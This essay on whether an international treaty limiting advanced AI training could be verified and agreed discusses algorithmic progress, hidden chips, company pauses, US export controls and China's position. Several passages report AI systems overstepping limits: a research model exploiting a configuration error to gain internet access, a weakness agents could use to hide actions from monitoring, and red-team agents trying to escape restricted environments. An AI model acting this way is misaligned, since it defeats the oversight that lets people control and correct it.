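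Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6, but its methods produced values from 1 to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the compute needed falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and suggests that much of the improvement may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

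Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.6× to 60× per year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the low estimate, for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the high one, based on the cheapest model to reach each level of ability. A commenter on the MIRI post thought that 60× was too high but that 3× was too low.

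| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit lasts if R is 100 | Limit lasts if R is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 9.8 years | 14.7 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Falling prices are a poor measure of algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on leading tests fell five- to tenfold a year, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and competition between companies. After adjusting for both, it estimates that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year.

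Algorithms may also improve more slowly under a treaty than they have in the past, because many improved methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain at very small scales could be only 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold over ten years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that measured progress would have been much slower if training runs had not kept growing. A treaty that stopped this growth might therefore last longer than the table suggests. But the small experiments in the 2025 paper used about a hundred-millionth of the compute that MIRI's treaty would allow, so nobody should rely on the extra time.

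Governments could also try to change R and g. If R is 1,000 and g is 3, getting ten times better at finding hidden chips would add 2.1 years, while slowing research so that g fell to 1.5 would add almost 11. This is why MIRI's treaty would restrict research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea. They think inspectors could check compliance partly through interviews, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They also warn that progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, and a similar discovery could suddenly shorten the time the limit lasts by almost two years.

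R could also shrink because people became able to hide more compute. If the amount they could hide doubled each year while the amount needed fell by two-thirds, a limit that started with R at 1,000 would last 3.9 years instead of 6.3.

### What kind of obstacle is each?

Sceptics reply that cheats could avoid large data centres by dividing a training run among many small ones. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of buildings. Limits on connections would help at sites that inspectors know about, but not at hidden ones. The MIRI treaty's limit of 16 chips is also meant to make such schemes impractical, though its drafters expect groups that small to be hard to find. At present a cheat would need many secret sites to match one large centre, and each site would add to the risk of discovery, but the cheat would need fewer sites as the compute required for training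 falls.

Existing chips are another problem, which grows the longer limits are delayed. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI. But AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so a hidden stock should lose much of its value if inspectors keep its owners from adding new chips.

Openly released models are the sceptics' best example. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published many of them. No treaty can retrieve every copy. MIRI's treaty therefore bans only large amounts of further training, which is reasonable as long as the published models aren't dangerous without it. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI research very much. By July 2026 the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were warning that automated AI development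 might outrun people's ability to control it. If published models were dangerous without further training, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them, which is much harder.

Some of these obstacles are hard constraints. Others are time limits, which a treaty can overcome only for some years, or engineering problems, which people could solve with enough money, work and access.

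| Obstacle | Kind | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall every copy of a published model | Hard constraint | Limits must come before dangerous models are public |
| Inspections can't prove that no hidden chips exist | Hard constraint | Certainty is impossible, but high confidence may not be |
| Dangerous systems need less compute each year | Time limit | The treaty must slow research, or expire |
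| Small groups of chips are hard to find | Time limit | Matters more as the compute needed falls |
| Millions of chips have no publicly identified owner | Engineering cost, rising with delay | Tracing them sooner is cheaper |
| Training is hard to tell from permitted use | Engineering cost | Switch off whatever inspectors can't check |
| Secure chips and trusted data centres don't exist yet | Engineering cost | Rely on inspectors in the meantime |

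Neither hard constraint prevents governments from limiting new, large training runs. The time limits are a much stronger argument against a permanent limit that relies on chips alone. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if efficiency kept improving, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

Inspections also can't stop a country that openly leaves the treaty and still has its chips. Monitoring would give other countries some warning, and keeping chips in a few known places would make them easier to disable. If governments destroyed both the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. MIRI's treaty keeps the chips and factories because its drafters want people to go on using today's AI, and they hope that inspections and the threat of enforcement will be enough.

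## Would governments and companies agree to limit advanced AI?

Governments and companies must accept a limit before inspectors can check it. In April 2026, Grace asked what makes that so hard. She named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI, who all say AI poses a huge risk to humanity but are racing to build it anyway. She asked whether a pause would really not happen if they talked it over and decided on one together. She accepted that China's leader would also have to agree, but asked what would prevent that. She wondered whether none of the executives has his phone number, he won't talk to them, or they have nothing he wants.

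Grace didn't answer her own questions. They are useful because each possible answer is a different obstacle, and some are much easier to remove than others.

### What stops four executives?

The four executives don't control the whole industry. Hassabis runs a subsidiary of Alphabet and would need the parent company's consent. Meta and several Chinese companies also train advanced models, and could catch up while the others paused. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all the American companies stopped, they might have several months before a Chinese company overtook them. That is too little time to solve a hard scientific problem, but much longer than any pause they have tried.

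Investors are another obstacle, since they usually want a fast-growing company to keep growing. But the law doesn't oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to race. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A board that honestly judged a model too dangerous to train would have a good legal defence. Investors have more influence through funding than through the law, because they can refuse to pay for the next data centre.

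Competition law is a bigger problem for a joint pause than for a pause by one company. According to Lawfare, companies that decided separately to pause would raise little concern. If they signed an agreement to pause, they would be competitors agreeing to restrict supply, which a court might treat as illegal without considering whether it did any good. A possible compromise is for each company to sign its own contract with the same auditor. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explores how American policy could allow cooperation on safety while keeping the main principles of competition law. During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies coordinated supplies of medical equipment under a federal agreement that protected them from antitrust claims. A government that wanted a pause could offer AI companies similar protection.

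The executives also have reasons to distrust one another. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, and Musk has sued both OpenAI and Altman. In March 2023, Musk registered xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A rival could reasonably have wondered whether he wanted the pause so that he could catch up. Inspections would help with this distrust because companies wouldn't have to guess whether their rivals were complying.

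Inspections wouldn't help if the executives disagree about whether to pause. In September 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But in November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants to slow it down. Part of the answer to Grace is that at least one of the four doesn't want to pause.

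In June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios. This is consistent with Amodei's view, since a company can want the ability to pause without wanting to pause now.

### Companies that stopped by themselves

OpenAI has paused some of its most important work more than once. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's August slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it did smaller ones. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much compute as running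 the monitored models. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause it delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

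OpenAI, a leading company, stopped some of its most valuable work at short notice while its rivals were free to continue, which is good evidence against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. But OpenAI was repairing particular faults and could resume once it thought it had fixed them. A halt meant to prevent superintelligence might have to last many years, with no repair that would obviously justify ending it.

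OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. In October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, Reuters reported. A rival considering a joint pause would want such claims to be independently checked.

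Anthropic also did not follow OpenAI's example in August. It argued that its own safeguards already prevented behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would be giving up about half of it.

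But the six-week delay hardly changes when dangerous AI is likely to arrive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this postponement, but the effect is small because Anthropic is continuing its other research and development.

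A shorter restriction could do more if it covered the right activity. Anthropic is also experimenting with waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop better ones. Lifland reports that if the company kept up this practice as AI became more capable, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that anyone assessing a pause should consider which work stops as well as how long it stops.

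### Two models withdrawn in one evening

The US government has also shown that it can stop a company from selling a model. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said in a message quoted by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day.

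The department used export controls, so it didn't need a new law. The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon about a way around the safeguards on Mythos 5, and the warning made the White House worry that China might gain access, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic meant this as an objection, but it also suggests that the government could halt new releases across the American industry.

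The order covered access to finished models. It did not stop Anthropic from training new ones and had no effect on developers in China. A government that wants to keep a powerful model away from its rivals may also want its own companies to build a more powerful one, so the order is weak evidence that Washington would accept a joint halt.

It also gives opponents of such powers a reason to worry. The government never published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials acted more to punish Anthropic, which had been feuding with the administration over military uses of its AI, than out of fear of the model. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

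### What Washington and Beijing want

The Trump administration opposes AI regulation in principle but intervenes case by case, which Axios' *AI+ Government* calls a "shadow AI policy". On 2 June 2026 it issued an executive order telling the national security agencies to develop a secret test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The order also created a system in which developers may volunteer unreleased models for assessment (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Later that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI said it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The administration reportedly completed the details of the voluntary system in August but did not publish them (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing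 System*).

The US government already limits AI in practice, whatever it says about regulation. But its measures mostly affect who may use a model and when, and none limits how capable a model may become.

China's government has called for international rules on AI while promoting the technology at home. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and the government published a plan calling for common safety standards and wider access to AI, but not for a halt. A month later it set a target for AI agents and devices to be used across more than 90% of the relevant parts of the economy and society by 2030. A limit that let China keep using today's AI would be much easier to reconcile with that target than a ban on all AI.

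The US and Chinese governments have made a few small agreements. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, during a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither agreement requires anyone to give up a model they want to build. They show that the two sides can discuss the dangers of AI, but not that they would make a real sacrifice.

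China's leader might suspect that a halt was meant to preserve an American lead, much as the Baruch Plan would have preserved the American monopoly on atomic knowledge. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. Those aims can be compatible, but Chinese officials may find it hard to trust a partner that is trying to hold them back. But a country that is losing the race also has a reason to welcome a halt.

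Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The pause would shrink the American lead, but it would also test Chinese intentions, which people now mostly guess at. Neither government appears to have publicly offered the other a joint halt with inspections, so nobody knows how either would respond.

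### What the public would accept

Most Americans say they would accept slower progress in return for safety. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and only 9% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed.

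These results make it hard to argue that voters would never tolerate a limit. But the Gallup question combined safety with data security, so someone who worried only about privacy might have said yes. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI. As with climate taxes, people may support a limit in a survey but oppose it once they have to give something up. Both surveys also predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

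Public opinion seems more favourable to AI in China than in the United States. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and people who like today's products may not want superintelligence. Still, the survey gives little reason to expect public pressure to push Beijing towards a halt.

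### Is AI too valuable to limit?

Some people argue that AI will be harder to limit than any weapon. A government that dismantles a nuclear warhead loses some military power but saves the cost of maintaining it, while one that limits advanced AI might give up economic growth, new medicines and military power. CFCs were also profitable, but manufacturers could replace them, and advanced AI has no comparable substitute. Stratfor warns that even the June 2026 limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models.

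This is a strong argument against expecting governments to ban AI altogether. It is a weaker argument against expecting them to limit the training of more powerful systems, because companies could go on selling the ones they have. According to Siddiqui, OpenAI had so many customers in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in order to save compute. If every developer stopped training better models at the same time, none of them would lose customers to a rival's new model.

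Limiting advanced AI could mean giving up a lot of economic growth. If more advanced AI would have raised a country's growth from 2% to 4% a year, a five-year halt would leave its economy about 9% smaller than it would otherwise have been. Governments have accepted losses of that size when they were frightened enough. The British economy shrank by about 10% in 2020, partly because the government closed businesses to slow the spread of COVID-19. But ministers could see hospitals filling up then, whereas they would be asked to limit AI before most of the harm had happened, and the benefits they gave up might have kept growing.

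The main reply to the economic argument is that a system nobody can control has no value to its owner. Leaders who shared that fear would each prefer to stop if the others did, which makes the situation an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. This reply works only if both sides believe in the danger. A US president who expects American engineers to control the system will consider it valuable, and may fear losing it to China more than the system itself. Evidence about whether developers can control their models could therefore do more to make a halt possible than another appeal for cooperation.

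### People who could stop but don't want to

Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. The last two are reasons not to want a pause, but they don't show that one is infeasible. The danger from authoritarian states is a reason not to pause unilaterally, and it would largely disappear if those states also paused and let inspectors confirm it. Amodei adds that if Anthropic came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop", so he evidently thinks his own company is able to stop.

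Amodei may have other reasons for thinking a worldwide pause infeasible, but these three don't establish it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how long safety will take. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small will require many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China.

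Other opponents seem to assume that people could slow AI down. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any deceleration of AI would cause deaths. A slowdown could do that only if it delayed something useful, so he is objecting to a slowdown that works. People who fear that a halt would give governments too much power are likewise worried that governments would succeed in enforcing it. Both objections may be right, but neither is evidence that a halt would fail.

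You can find out which objection someone holds by asking whether they would accept a joint halt if China offered one tomorrow with full inspections. Someone who says yes doubts that China would agree or keep its word, and successful talks could change their mind. Better inspections won't persuade someone who says no, because they oppose the halt itself.

### Whose choice would remove each obstacle?

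Some of these obstacles would disappear if one group changed its mind, while others need both governments to act:

| Obstacle | Who could remove it |
|---|---|
| A company fears losing ground to American rivals | The other companies, or Congress by binding them all |
| Investors want growth | Boards willing to disappoint them |
| Competition law discourages a joint pause | Congress, or partly the Justice Department |
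| The US government wants to stay ahead of China | The president and Congress, more easily if China also stops |
| China fears a permanent American lead | Both governments, by agreeing on fair terms |
| Each country expects the other to cheat | Both governments, by admitting inspectors |
| Leaders disagree about the danger | Nobody by decision alone, though evidence may help |

None of these is a hard constraint. But several people would have to choose differently at about the same time, which is much less likely than any one of them doing so. Suppose a voluntary pause required five American companies to agree, and each had an independent 70% chance of agreeing. The chance that all five agreed would be only 17%. The real chance would probably be higher, because each company would be more willing if the others were. A law would replace those five decisions with one by Congress, though Congress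 may be harder to persuade than any of the companies.

The most encouraging sign would be two rivals stopping the same kind of training at the same time and letting the same outsiders check. A company staying paused after a competitor released a better model would also be encouraging, since no company that paused in 2026 clearly did this. Talks between governments about limiting how models are trained would be much stronger evidence of willingness than the incident hotline.

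A joint halt would look less likely if one government made a fair offer with inspections and the other refused to discuss it, or if a company abandoned a pause because a rival had gained ground. Another promise to "pace" AI should hardly change the estimate, because all the leading companies already use the word, according to Axios.
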